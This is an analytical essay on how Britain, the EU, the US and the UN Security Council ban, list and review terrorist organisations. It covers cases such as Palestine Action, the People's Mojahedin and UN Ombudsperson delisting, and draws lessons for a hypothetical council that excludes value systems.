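A German party stays legal until six judges of the constitutional court have voted against it. In Britain, by contrast, a minister bans a terrorist organisation first, and judges review the ban only if somebody brings a case. Supporters say that a ban, like an asset freeze, depends on surprise. But a group that doesn't deserve a ban loses members, funds and reputation while it waits for a court to overturn it.

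### How Britain bans an organisation

Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary, Britain's interior minister, may ban an organisation if she believes it is "concerned in terrorism". That covers committing terrorist acts, preparing for them, encouraging them or being involved in some other way. Terrorism means using or threatening serious violence, serious damage to property or certain other harms to influence the government or intimidate the public, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The definition covers any such cause, so the minister doesn't have to judge whether it is a good one.

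The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) describes the first four steps of the procedure. The Act and its regulations set out the other two.

1. Officials and police advise the Home Secretary, who decides whether she believes the organisation meets the test.
2. If it does, she considers whether a ban would be proportionate. Her published policy lists five factors, including the scale of the organisation's activities and the threat it poses to Britain, but she may consider others.
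3. Both Houses of Parliament vote on the order. In an urgent case she can impose the ban first and ask for approval afterwards.
4. The ban takes effect, with no end date. Belonging to the organisation or inviting support for it now carries up to 14 years in prison. Displaying something that suggests support carries up to six months.
5. The organisation, or anyone the ban affects, can ask the Home Secretary to lift it. She has 90 days to answer.
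6. If she refuses, they can appeal to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, a tribunal that hears secret evidence with the help of special advocates. If it finds the refusal unlawful, it can order her to ask Parliament to lift the ban.

The Act partly solves the problem of who may speak for a banned group, because prosecutors can't use an application or appeal as evidence that the applicant belongs to the group or supports it. A council should give the same protection to anyone who petitions on behalf of an excluded value system.

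Parliament's vote is a limited safeguard because members can accept or reject an order but can't amend it. In July 2025 a single order covered the protest group Palestine Action, a neo-Nazi network called Maniacs Murder Cult and the Russian Imperial Movement. A member who wanted to ban only the last two couldn't vote for that.

### The People's Mojahedin in three systems

The People's Mojahedin of Iran began in 1965 as an armed opposition to the Shah. After the 1979 revolution it fought the Islamic Republic, operating mainly from bases in Iraq after 1986. It says it ended its military operations in 2001, and American forces disarmed it in 2003. Britain, the European Union and the United States had all listed it as terrorist, and reviewers in each system had to assess a group that claimed to have given up violence.

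Britain banned the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran in March 2001. A year later a judge refused to hear a direct challenge because he thought it belonged before the appeal commission. In 2006, 35 members of the two Houses of Parliament asked the Home Secretary to lift the ban, and he refused. On appeal, the commission read all the evidence, including the secret part. It said it would examine closely whether he had reasonable grounds to believe that the group was still concerned in terrorism. It would have given him more latitude on whether to use his power, but the case never reached that question. In November 2007 the commission called his refusal "perverse" and ordered him to start lifting the ban. The government tried to appeal, but judges turned it down in May 2008 and said that the secret evidence only strengthened their view. Parliament removed the group from the list in June.

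The EU had listed the group in May 2002 based on the British ban. In December 2006 the EU's lower court annulled the listing because the EU's ministers had given the group no reasons and no hearing. The ministers supplied reasons and listed it again in 2007. After the commission's ruling in London, they kept the group on the list but didn't adequately explain why that ruling made no difference. The court annulled this decision too, in October 2008. By then Britain had lifted its ban, and the ministers had relisted the group, this time based on a French criminal investigation. They told the group about the new material only after relisting it, and France wouldn't let the judges see part of its file. The court annulled that listing in December 2008. The ministers removed the group from the list in January 2009, and France lost a final appeal in December 2011.

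A decision-maker who loses one basis for listing a group as terrorist can look for another while the group stays listed. A council that changes its grounds for excluding a value system should give fresh notice and restore the holders' share until it has proved the new case.

The US Secretary of State listed the group in 1997. A federal appeals court could read her whole file, including secret material that the group's lawyers never saw, but it checked only whether the file substantially supported her decision. It refused to review her judgement that the group threatened American security, because it considered that a political question. In June 2001 the court ruled that she should have shown the group the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The court left the listing in force while the Secretary did so, and in 2003 it upheld a new one.

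The group asked for removal in 2008. Condoleezza Rice refused in January 2009, and in 2010 the court found that the State Department had again failed to give the group a proper chance to answer the unclassified evidence, but again left the listing in force. Nearly two years later Rice's successor, Hillary Clinton, still hadn't made a new decision, so in June 2012 the court gave her four months to make one, after which it would remove the listing itself. She removed the group from the list that September. Her department mentioned the group's renunciation of violence, the lack of confirmed attacks for over a decade and its cooperation in leaving its base in Iraq. The group had also campaigned hard, with help from former American officials, some of whom took large fees to speak for it.

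| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers saw | All the evidence | What governments would release | The Secretary's whole file |
| What they asked | Were there reasonable grounds to believe the group was still concerned in terrorism? | Had ministers given reasons, heard the group and shown a valid basis? | Did the file support the listing, and could the group reply? |
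| What ended the listing | The tribunal's order | Removal by ministers after three annulments | The Secretary's decision under a court deadline |
| Time on the list | 7 years | Nearly 7 years | 15 years |

The American listing lasted longest even though the judges there could also read the secret material. Their test was easier for the government to pass, and when the government failed it, they sent the case back without lifting the listing. A reviewer of exclusions should have a deadline to enforce and at least the power to suspend an exclusion while the council reconsiders it.

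None of these reviewers judged the group's beliefs, which mixed Islam and Marxism with intense loyalty to its leaders. The group could win by showing that it had stopped fighting. Holders of a value system can't hand over their beliefs the way the group handed over its tanks, but a council could still ask whether they are now doing or preparing any harm.

### How the government banned Palestine Action

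Huda Ammori helped found Palestine Action in 2020. Its members often blocked entrances or sprayed red paint at companies with links to Israel, especially the arms firm Elbit Systems, according to Reuters' *Britain's ban on Palestine Action group to be considered by top court*. Some also smashed equipment with sledgehammers. The group carried out 385 actions in five years. Officials assessed three of them, at factories in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol, as terrorism because they seriously damaged property. A police officer suffered a fractured spine in the Bristol raid. In June 2026, a judge sentenced four activists to a total of more than 20 years over that raid, as JNS's *UK Supreme Court to reconsider Palestine Action ban* (2026) reports.

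In March 2025 a group of officials and police unanimously recommended a ban. They told the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, that they knew of no earlier ban based on damage to property. Cooper accepted the recommendation in May, but the process paused while officials gathered more information. On 20 June activists broke into an air force base and damaged two military aircraft. Cooper confirmed the ban that day and announced it on 23 June, and it took effect on 5 July.

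Ammori went to the High Court. The government said she should instead ask Cooper to lift the ban and then go to the appeal commission, as the People's Mojahedin had done. The High Court's *Ammori press summary* (2025) records that the judge rejected this route partly because it would take too long. That October, the government lost its appeal on this point. According to westmidlands.news, the appeal judges said the commission existed to review whether a ban should continue and was "never intended" for contesting an initial ban.

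On 13 February 2026 three High Court judges found the ban unlawful. They quashed it later that month but left it in force while the government appealed. On 15 June five judges of the Court of Appeal restored it.

### Where the two courts differed

The two courts reached opposite conclusions but agreed on several points. The High Court's summary of its ruling, *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), describes Palestine Action as a group that promotes its cause through crime. Both courts denied that this was civil disobedience, since members acted secretly and tried to avoid arrest. Ammori didn't dispute that the group was concerned in terrorism. Both courts also rejected the government's claim that the group's supporters had no free speech rights to weigh. The dispute was therefore about whether Cooper should have used a power she clearly had.

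The High Court's first objection concerned the minister's published policy. The judges thought the policy was meant to limit the power to ban, so she needed a particular reason for banning this group. She had relied on the extra offences and police powers that a ban brings, but every ban brings those, so they weren't a reason to ban this group in particular.

The Court of Appeal replied that the policy is a short, loosely worded guide with an open list of factors. A ban would also be more useful against some groups than others, and would achieve little, for example, if nearly all the members lived abroad. The legal scholars Luo and Tan (2026), in *Non-Textual, Purposive Limits on Policy*, had already criticised the High Court for reading limits into the policy that its text didn't contain. They and the appeal judges may well be right about the text, but the High Court's principle is still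 a good one for exclusions, because a council could say that excluding any rival would make that rival easier to control.

The second objection was that the ban did too much damage to free speech and free assembly. British judges test this by asking whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance. The government has to show that the ban passes all four tests.

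Ammori proposed three milder measures: injunctions sought by companies, court orders freezing activists' assets or restricting their behaviour, and prosecutions for ordinary crimes. The Court of Appeal answered that injunctions would leave private firms to bear the cost and risk, and that measures against individuals would leave the network intact. It added that prosecutions usually come after the damage, and that a secretive group is hard to catch while it is still planning. A statement of reasons for an exclusion should likewise give a specific answer to each proposed alternative.

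The High Court weighed only the group's terrorist acts and concluded that their scale and persistence didn't yet justify a ban. The three acts were under 1% of the group's actions, though that share means little by itself, since harmless actions lower it without making the terrorist acts less serious. The Court of Appeal weighed everything the group did. Officials had reported 158 actions between August 2024 and June 2025, including 28 that caused significant damage, and expected further terrorist acts within a year. The appeal judges thought the High Court had focused too much on the past and too little on this escalation.

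They accepted that the ban would frighten some law-abiding people away from lawful protests. But they thought it left the core of free speech intact, because anyone may still support the Palestinian cause, oppose Israel or call for Elbit to close. The ban covers only support for the organisation. The Supreme Court had drawn the same distinction earlier in 2026 when it upheld the offence of expressing support for a banned group, as Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court delivers important judgment concerning proscription offences* (2026) explains.

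A council that excludes a value system can't use this defence, because it condemns the aims themselves. Other people can still lawfully pursue a banned organisation's aims, but the holders of an excluded value system have nothing similar left to support.

### How far to trust the minister

The courts differed most about deference, the weight a reviewer gives to the original decision-maker's judgement. The High Court allowed Cooper "some latitude" because she was responsible for public safety. The Court of Appeal said this badly understated the latitude she was owed. It assessed the case itself but gave her a wide margin on all four questions. That margin did not extend to how the ban affected individuals, where she had no special expertise.

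A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let m be the minister's estimate of the probability that a ban is justified, r the reviewer's own estimate, and w the weight that the reviewer gives to the minister's. The reviewer then acts on

w × m + (1 − w) × r

Suppose the standard of proof is 75%, the minister is 90% sure, and the reviewer averages the minister's estimate with her own, giving the minister's a weight of w. If w is 0.2, she lifts the ban when her own estimate is below about 71%. If w is 0.8, she lifts it only when her own estimate is below 15%. Judges don't calculate like this, but heavy deference can make a demanding standard very weak in practice.

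The appeal judges said they deferred to Cooper because she had access to expert advice and was accountable to Parliament and the public. Expertise is a good reason to defer if the experts know more than the reviewer or have predicted well before. The judges had read the open and secret material that Cooper saw, so they were relying on the officials' skill at interpreting it. At least one official forecast now looks doubtful. The officials who recommended the ban expected its severe penalties to "deter rather than embolden individuals". By November 2026 the police had arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), many of them for holding signs. The ban may still have deterred saboteurs, who were the greater worry, but it emboldened many other people.

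Accountability is a reason to defer to a minister, but it doesn't carry over to exclusions. Voters who dislike a Home Secretary's bans can, at least in principle, help remove her from office, whereas people who have lost their voice in a settlement can't remove the council, whose members may also gain from the exclusion. Amnesty International and Liberty, two human rights organisations, argued that Cooper deserved less deference because Parliament had barely scrutinised the ban. The Court of Appeal disagreed because it was deferring to the minister, not to Parliament.

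The appeal judges also said that Cooper's decision "may have been borderline", and that this did not reduce the latitude she was due. A borderline case for permanently excluding a value system should fail.

### No hearing beforehand

Neither court thought that Cooper had to consult Palestine Action before banning it. The Court of Appeal thought Parliament had implicitly ruled this out, because the Act provides a way to get a ban lifted but no way to object beforehand. The judges also thought it would be odd, and often impractical, to make a minister consult a group that she believes is engaged in terrorism.

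In the People's Mojahedin cases, by contrast, American judges had required notice before a listing unless the government could show a need for secrecy, and EU judges had required it before a relisting. The British rule also fits the facts of this case badly. Officials had worked on the ban for more than four months, and Cooper announced it twelve days before it took effect, so it was no longer a surprise. She could have asked for written objections in that time. But the group might have had little to say, since both courts complained that Ammori's side had told them surprisingly little about the group's members and organisation.

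Ammori also pointed to protest groups that the government hadn't banned, including Just Stop Oil, Extinction Rebellion and an animal rights campaign that had done about £1 million of damage. The Court of Appeal found them too different to compare, because officials hadn't assessed them as concerned in terrorism. This is partly circular as a test of consistency, since the government decides which groups to assess. But the judges added that the evidence showed no terrorist offences by the other groups. A council that faces this complaint should apply its criterion directly to what the other group did, even if nobody has accused that group before.

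### Critics and the Supreme Court

The ban has critics well outside the movement, including a former director of public prosecutions and a former head of the security service, according to UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case*. The same report describes new UN Human Rights Committee guidance that criticises vaguely worded laws against "extremism". The guidance doesn't mention Palestine Action, but the committee's vice-chair named Britain among the countries that had prompted it. Liberty's *Counter-terrorism / Terrorism offences* calls the ban a disproportionate use of counter-terrorism powers.

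Two Jewish organisations, the Community Security Trust and the Jewish Leadership Council, defended the ban before the Supreme Court. They said activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses, and that lifting the ban would revive a dangerous movement. The Jewish Bloc, an alliance of Jewish groups that campaign for Palestinians, called this a misrepresentation that confused opposition to Israel with antisemitism. A body deciding whether to exclude a value system would need to hear from the people it hopes to protect, and should expect them to disagree with one another.

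The Supreme Court's case page, *R (Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), shows that in July the court let Ammori appeal only on free speech and assembly. It refused to reopen the argument about the policy, so the Court of Appeal's decision on that point is final. Five justices heard the case on 4 and 5 November, with one session in private. They included Lord Reed and Lord Sales, who had written or co-written some of the judgments the Court of Appeal relied on for its wide margin.

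The justices pressed Ammori's lawyers on whether the group was responsible for the police officer's injury. Her barrister, Raza Husain, acknowledged that the group hasn't condemned the attack, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action refuses to apologise for sledgehammer attack against policewoman*. His colleague argued that the other raiders neither intended nor expected it. Lord Reed said such injuries might be likely when people go in armed with sledgehammers. Batasuna's silence about ETA's attacks had raised a similar question at the European Court of Human Rights.

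The justices had not ruled by late November, and the ban stays in force until they do. Ammori says she will go to the European Court of Human Rights if she loses.

### When weak review is worse than none

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects to this whole model. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he distinguishes legal black holes, where the law doesn't restrain officials at all, from grey holes, where it restrains them so weakly that they can do almost as they please. He considers grey holes more dangerous, because a detainee's right to a hearing makes his detention look lawful even if the hearing had little chance of freeing him. Judges who take part lend their reputation to a decision they didn't really control.

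In a 2009 article, *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule replied that grey holes are unavoidable. Legislators can't foresee every emergency, so they write flexible standards like "reasonable", and judges apply them less strictly when they fear that a mistake could lead to deaths. He may be right about how judges behave, but the public may still mistake weak review for strong review.

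The People's Mojahedin case shows that review by the British commission can be more than a formality, since the commission made a minister lift a ban he wanted to keep. It seems to have done this only once. In 2020 it found fault with a refusal to lift the ban on the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group, but the minister reconsidered and refused again. The Palestine Action case is harder to classify. The appeal judges examined the evidence afresh, published detailed reasons and ruled against the government on one point, but they gave the minister so much latitude that it is hard to tell what mistake would have made her lose.

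Dyzenhaus's objection is an argument for stronger review, since abolishing weak review would leave the holders of a value system with no review at all. A council's reviewer could state in each ruling what evidence would have changed the result, and what she would have decided if she had given the council's opinion no weight. If she often writes that she would have decided the other way, everyone can see that the council is in effect deciding its own appeals.

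### The order against Antifa

On 22 September 2025 President Trump signed an order designating Antifa a "domestic terrorist organization". Antifa is short for "anti-fascist", a label that many activists and local groups use without sharing a leader or membership list.

The order has little legal basis. The statute that the Secretary of State used against the People's Mojahedin covers only foreign organisations, and Congress has never created a similar list for domestic ones. Federal law defines domestic terrorism, but the definition gives nobody the power to ban a group. The order therefore directs agencies to use their existing powers, and doesn't make it a crime to belong to Antifa or support it. In October 2025 prosecutors in Texas charged two people they called members of an Antifa cell with supporting terrorism, but under a law that doesn't depend on designation. The following month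 the State Department listed four left-wing groups in Germany, Italy and Greece under the statute on foreign organisations, which does have criteria and allows an appeal to a court.

Nobody had to apply a statutory test before imposing the domestic label, Congress didn't vote on it, and the order contains no way to ask for removal. People can fight a charge or an investigation that follows from the label, but to challenge the label itself, they must first persuade a judge that it has harmed them personally. That harm may well come from a bank that closes their account or an employer who is afraid to hire them.

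This measure comes closest of all these to condemning a value system, because little except a shared outlook connects the people it describes. It also involves the least procedure. A settlement could guard against a similar shortcut by forbidding the council to call any value system intolerable, even in a resolution with no legal force, before completing the full exclusion procedure for that system.

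## An independent reviewer without a court: removal from United Nations sanctions lists

No court can order the United Nations Security Council to take a name off a sanctions list, whereas British judges can quash a minister's ban. The Council has fifteen member states, five of which are permanent and have a veto. Under the UN Charter, every country must carry out the Council's decisions, even if they conflict with another treaty. The Council leaves most listings to committees of the same fifteen states. But since 2009 it has let an independent Ombudsperson review its Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State, and it has never overturned one of the Ombudsperson's recommendations.

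### How the Council came to accept review

Biersteker and van den Herik trace how the procedure grew:

| Year | What a listed person could do | What could still keep him on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Nothing | No procedure for removal existed |
| 2002 | Ask his own government to approach the government that had proposed listing him | Either government could refuse |
| 2006 | Write to the Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat | The office only forwarded requests, and any committee member could object |
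| 2009 | Petition the Ombudsperson, if he was on the Al-Qaida list | Any committee member could still object |
| 2011 | The same | All fifteen members had to reject a recommendation to remove him, or one had to refer it to the full Council |
| 2024 | Petition a stronger Focal Point, if he was on any other list | The Focal Point can't make recommendations, and any committee member can object |

The committees decide by consensus, which gave each member great power before 2011. Suppose each of the fifteen has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a removal. If they all have to agree, the removal succeeds only

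0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of the time.

Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, proposed changes that led to reverse consensus, under which a recommendation to remove a name fails only if all fifteen members reject it. On the same assumption, all fifteen would almost never do so. The real chance is higher because allies often vote together, but the permanent members include rivals who seldom all agree.

As an exception to this rule, a single member can refer the recommendation to the full Council, where a permanent member could presumably veto the removal. This exception has not yet kept any petitioner on the list.

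Reverse consensus might protect an excluded value system much less than it protects a person on a sanctions list. If three parties have divided a fourth party's share, all three have a reason to reject a recommendation to readmit it, and a unanimous vote blocks readmission. The rule works only if at least one voting member gains nothing from the exclusion.

The Council was slow to accept arguments of principle for review. Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council, describes a working group that had six months to make recommendations on sanctions and then disagreed for years. Courts couldn't overrule the Council, but they had more effect because the Council relies on governments to freeze money and stop people at borders, and European governments have to obey European courts. After Kadi won his first case in 2008, some feared that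 Europe might stop enforcing UN listings, which would weaken the obligation to enforce them everywhere else. The Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months later.

The Security Council conceded only part of what its critics wanted. It let the Ombudsperson review only the Al-Qaida list, because that list had produced nearly all the lawsuits and because the Council wanted to keep removals from complicating peace talks in other conflicts.

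This history partly answers the worry that no procedure can bind a very powerful decision-maker. The Council accepted a reviewer because it needed other people's cooperation. A council that could enforce its exclusions alone would face much less pressure to accept one.

### One petition from start to finish

Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, has been Ombudsperson since February 2022. The *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) gives the dates of a successful petition by Yassine Chekkouri.

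Malanjum's office sent the petition to the committee on 23 June 2023 and spent six months gathering information. At this stage the Ombudsperson asks for facts and evidence from governments, including those that proposed the listing and that of the country where the petitioner lives. He also consults the Monitoring Team, experts who assist the committee. Governments often do not reply. In the two cases that the committee decided between April and September 2024, seven never did.

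The next stage, a dialogue with the petitioner, took four months in Chekkouri's case. The Ombudsperson exchanges questions and answers with the petitioner and any lawyer he has, and usually travels to interview him. Malanjum considers meeting in person critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind.

The committee received Malanjum's report and recommendation on 23 April 2024. The Ombudsperson has to decide whether the information provides a "reasonable and credible" basis for the listing today. If a national court has ruled on the same facts, he looks at the evidence behind the judgment but isn't bound by the court's conclusions. Once the petitioner has answered the allegations, Malanjum expects governments to rebut the answer, or at least to explain why the published reasons still hold.

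The reviewer may find too little evidence that the petitioner ever had a link to Al-Qaida. Even then, he doesn't rule on whether the committee was wrong to list the petitioner, because he makes no assumptions about what it knew at the time. Committee members probably find his recommendations easier to accept because they can remove a name without admitting a mistake. But an innocent person then gets the same result as someone who left Al-Qaida last year, with no official admission that the listing was wrong.

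A reviewer of exclusions should say whether the council misread a value system or its holders have since changed it. If the council misread it, other people with the same beliefs should also be safe from exclusion, but if the holders gave up a belief, people who still hold it have no such assurance.

Malanjum presented his report on 21 June, and the committee removed Chekkouri on 23 August. Chekkouri received formal notice on 6 September, more than fourteen months after the process began. In another case that summer, the committee heard the report and decided the same day to keep the petitioner on the list. A recommendation to keep a listing leaves it in force, but a recommendation to remove one takes effect only after a waiting period, during which members can reject it or refer it to the Council.

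Petitioners used to receive only a summary of the report. Since June 2024 they have been entitled to the report itself, whatever the result, with passages blacked out only for security reasons. This is an improvement because someone who wants to apply again can see what they have to answer.

### Removals, refusals and secrecy

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions. The committee had decided 102 of them after the full procedure, granting 71 and refusing 31. The granted petitions took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. At least one more removal followed in June 2025, as the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) records.

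Petitions used to succeed more often. In figures from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2019), 57 of the first 74 decisions, or 77%, were removals. Of the 28 decisions between then and September 2024, 14, or 50%, were removals. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. The people with the strongest cases may have applied first, later Ombudspersons may have been stricter, or governments may have supplied better evidence. Outsiders can't tell which, because the reports are confidential.

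Malanjum has suggested publishing edited reports when a name comes off the list, though he acknowledges that governments might then share less information with him. Publication would also help with refusals, although the petitioner's name would have to stay secret. If the Ombudsperson finds three of four allegations baseless but thinks the fourth is enough to keep someone on the list, the committee can still leave all four in its published summary of reasons. Malanjum has repeatedly asked the committee to consider correcting these summaries. He thinks this is especially important for people who petition again.

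Confidentiality also creates an imbalance within the committee. When someone petitions again, the permanent members can consult the earlier reports, but the ten elected members may not have access to them. The permanent members, who already have the most power, may therefore be the only ones who know why the last petition failed.

The Ombudsperson's unbroken record of accepted recommendations doesn't prove independence. The recommendations may have been good, and reverse consensus makes them hard to reject, but an Ombudsperson could also achieve that record by recommending only what the members would accept. In 2024 Malanjum reminded governments not to "influence or coax" him towards a result. A better test would be how often he recommends removal against the wishes of the government that proposed the listing, and the office could publish that number without naming anyone.

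### Why fewer people went to court

Biersteker and van den Herik count 50 court challenges to UN listings that ended between 2000 and 2023:

| When the challenge ended | Al-Qaida list | Other lists |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the Ombudsperson's start in 2010 | 18 | 1 |
| After that, to the end of 2017 | 14 | 4 |
| 2018 to 2023 | 0 | 13 |

The last case about the Al-Qaida list ended in June 2017. Biersteker and van den Herik take this as a sign that the Ombudsperson's office works and that courts accept it as a proper place to seek removal. Lawsuits continued over the other lists, none of which had an Ombudsperson, and this fits their view. By August 2017 the office's procedure had also removed 52 people from the list, which gave them less reason to sue.

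But some courts have refused to hear a case until the person has gone to the Ombudsperson. These refusals show respect for the office, but they would reduce the number of lawsuits even if the office did its job badly. The lists also cover different kinds of people and organizations. Of the 17 challenges to other lists since 2010, seven came from Iranian banks, shipping companies and other firms, which can probably afford lawyers more easily than most people accused of links to Al-Qaida. Some of those people, such as Islamic State commanders in hiding, are unlikely to sue at all.

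Malanjum has also found that many listed people don't know about his office, and thinks this may explain why so few apply. People who haven't heard of a procedure designed for them may not know they could go to court either. The count also leaves out any lawsuit that was unresolved at the end of 2023.

Petitioners who lost would provide better evidence, since they still had a reason to sue. The committee had refused 16 petitions by August 2017 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2017) and 22 by early 2021 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021). None of the six refusals between those dates had led to a completed court challenge by the end of 2023. Perhaps the petitioners thought the procedure had been fair, but they may also have run out of money or given up hope. Six cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and researchers can't ask the petitioners because their names are secret.

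### What the reviewer depends on

The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's administration, appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the committee whose listings the Ombudsperson will review. The UN hired earlier Ombudspersons on consultants' contracts, which gave them little security. The Secretariat still administers the office. Malanjum says it increasingly lets him manage his own staff, but that he doesn't have full autonomy. He also says the UN's cash shortage has made it hard to plan interviews abroad. He may therefore have to judge petitioners' credibility without meeting them, which can harm them even if nobody intends it.

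Gaps between Ombudspersons have done more obvious harm. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati succeeded Catherine Marchi-Uhel in the post (Free Malaysia Today, *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council's Ombudsperson*, 2022). She left in 2017, and the Secretary-General didn't appoint him until May 2018. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) reported that in February 2018 its staff had only "informally started" to gather information on a new petition. The committee decided just one case between August 2017 and February 2019. The office still has no deputy who could take over.

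In *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, Guterres (2024) extended Malanjum's appointment to 13 February 2027, the longest service UN rules allow. The office's mandate lasts until 17 June 2027, so unless the Secretary-General finds a successor by February, petitioners will again have an office without an Ombudsperson.

Everyone stays on the list while the reviewer's post is vacant, so governments that dislike removals lose nothing by delaying an appointment. A settlement could reverse that incentive by suspending an exclusion if no reviewer has considered it by a fixed date. It could also have each reviewer stay until a successor arrives. To protect the reviewer from pressure, the parties could give her one long term with no reappointment and set aside her budget in advance. The council should have no more say in choosing her than the holders of the excluded value system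 do.

A secure reviewer still needs access to evidence. By September 2024 the Ombudsperson had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one arrangement for a particular case. Malanjum relies only on information gathered during the review, so intelligence that a government withholds can't count against the petitioner. But the government can also withhold material that would help the petitioner, and neither the petitioner nor Malanjum would know it existed. A council's reviewer should therefore be able to demand the whole file, and should treat an unexplained refusal as a reason to end the exclusion.

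### A reviewer who may not recommend

Of the UN's 879 listings in 2025, 536 (61%) were on lists that the Ombudsperson can't review. People on those lists have to use the Focal Point. Even the original version of the Focal Point sometimes helped. Aisha Qadhafi, a daughter of the former Libyan ruler, won a case in the EU's courts over her travel ban. She also applied through the Focal Point, with the Libyan government's support, and in October 2023 the UN committee lifted the ban but kept her assets frozen.

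In 2022 the Council said it intended to consider letting the Ombudsperson take petitions from people on its new Haiti list. A year later it spoke of improving the Focal Point instead, and it made those improvements in July 2024 in Resolution 2744. The new Focal Point will have up to four months to gather information and two months for a dialogue with the petitioner, a process much like the Ombudsperson's. Its report will set out the main arguments on each side but cannot include a recommendation.

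That omission matters because reverse consensus can't operate without a recommendation. The committee instead uses ordinary consensus, which lets a single member keep someone on the list even after a thorough and favourable report. Biersteker and van den Herik suggest arranging each report so that an impartial reader can see which result it supports. This might persuade an undecided member, but a determined opponent can ignore it. They also worry that the weaker procedure will come to seem normal, since it covers fourteen sets of sanctions and the Ombudsperson covers one.

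So far, nobody has been able to use the new procedure. According to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*, it starts only once there is a new Focal Point. When the Council adopted the resolution, China's delegate hoped for an early appointment, but only after the Secretariat had obtained Council members' consent, according to a United Nations meeting summary. In late 2024 the Secretary-General requested money for the office for 2025, United Nations budget papers show. When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, accepted in January 2026, he still hadn't appointed anyone, mainly because the permanent members disagreed. He doesn't appear to have done so since.

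If every member of a council must approve the reviewer, any member can stop the reviews by rejecting every candidate. The parties to a settlement could agree on a list of acceptable reviewers before any exclusion, then draw from it by lot when they need a reviewer.

Disputes about other sanctions have also disrupted the committees. In February 2026 the Al-Qaida committee had no chair, so the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) went out under the president's name. By August the quarrel over who should lead the committees had lasted a record eight months, largely because of a dispute about Iran, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). Despite the deadlock, the Al-Qaida committee removed names in February and May.

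### Removal without a petition

One of those removals shows how differently the committee can treat a group with powerful supporters. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham grew out of Al-Qaida's former branch in Syria. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, headed the coalition that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024 and then became president. The UN removed him from the list in November 2025 and removed the group, which had by then dissolved, on 27 February 2026.

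Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list*, reports that the United States pushed for the group's removal so that Syria's new government could attract money for reconstruction. China objected at first. Maya Ungar, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, thought China cared less about the group itself than about gaining influence over Syria's policy towards Uighur militants, whom China regards as a security threat.

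The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* gives no reason for the removal and mentions no petition or Ombudsperson's report. It reprints the old entry, in which the group "remains aligned with Al-Qaida". The group no longer existed, so the committee may well have been right to remove it. A movement that governed a country could rely on diplomacy instead of the months of inquiry that Chekkouri had to go through. Diplomacy could also have kept the group on the list for reasons that had little to do with its conduct.

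Members of a settlement could bargain over exclusions in the same way, agreeing to readmit a rival only if it supported them on something else. To limit this, the council could be free to readmit a value system at any time, as long as it met its duty to publish reasons. Requiring a full review before every readmission would be a poor remedy, because a wrongly excluded group would have to wait longer.

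## After the decision: expiry, periodic review and enforcement

Yassine Chekkouri got an independent review of his UN listing only because he asked for one. An excluded group may be too poor, scattered or frightened to ask, so a settlement could require somebody to reconsider every exclusion by a fixed date. Governments that ban organisations have tried several arrangements:

| Design | Example | Next decision | If nobody acts after that |
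|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic confirmation | India's unlawful associations | Within six months of the ban | The ban ends when its term runs out |
| Lapse | Australia's terrorist listings, under a 2010 rule | After three years | The listing ends |
| Scheduled review | Terrorist lists of the EU and the United States | Every six months in the EU, every five years in the US | The group stays listed |
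| Review on request | Britain's banned organisations | When somebody applies | The group stays banned |

An official who lifts a ban may be blamed for the next attack, while one who renews a ban on a harmless group is seldom criticised for it. If bans lapse unless renewed, a group can come off the list without any official risking that blame. Britain's bans do not lapse in this way. David Anderson, then the country's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, reported that officials thought up to 14 banned groups no longer met the legal test. He recommended time limits, but ministers declined.

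Until 2004, United States listings of foreign terrorist organisations expired after two years. They no longer expire, but the Secretary of State must review a listing after five years if the group hasn't petitioned for removal in the meantime. No court may examine the result of that review.

More frequent reviews correct more wrongful exclusions, but they also create more chances to readmit an intolerable value system by mistake. Suppose each review has an independent 30% chance of correcting a wrongful exclusion and a 5% chance of mistakenly readmitting an intolerable system. Over ten reviews, a wrongful exclusion has a 97% chance of being corrected, but an intolerable system has a 40% chance of being readmitted. If officials copy the previous decision, ten reviews may be little better than one. The EU kept the Tamil Tigers on its list for years after Sri Lanka's army defeated them in 2009,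 though it reviewed the list every six months. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that ministers needed to show a continuing risk and couldn't rely only on old national decisions. A council would probably do better with fewer reviews, each by people who took no part in the last one.

### India's tribunals

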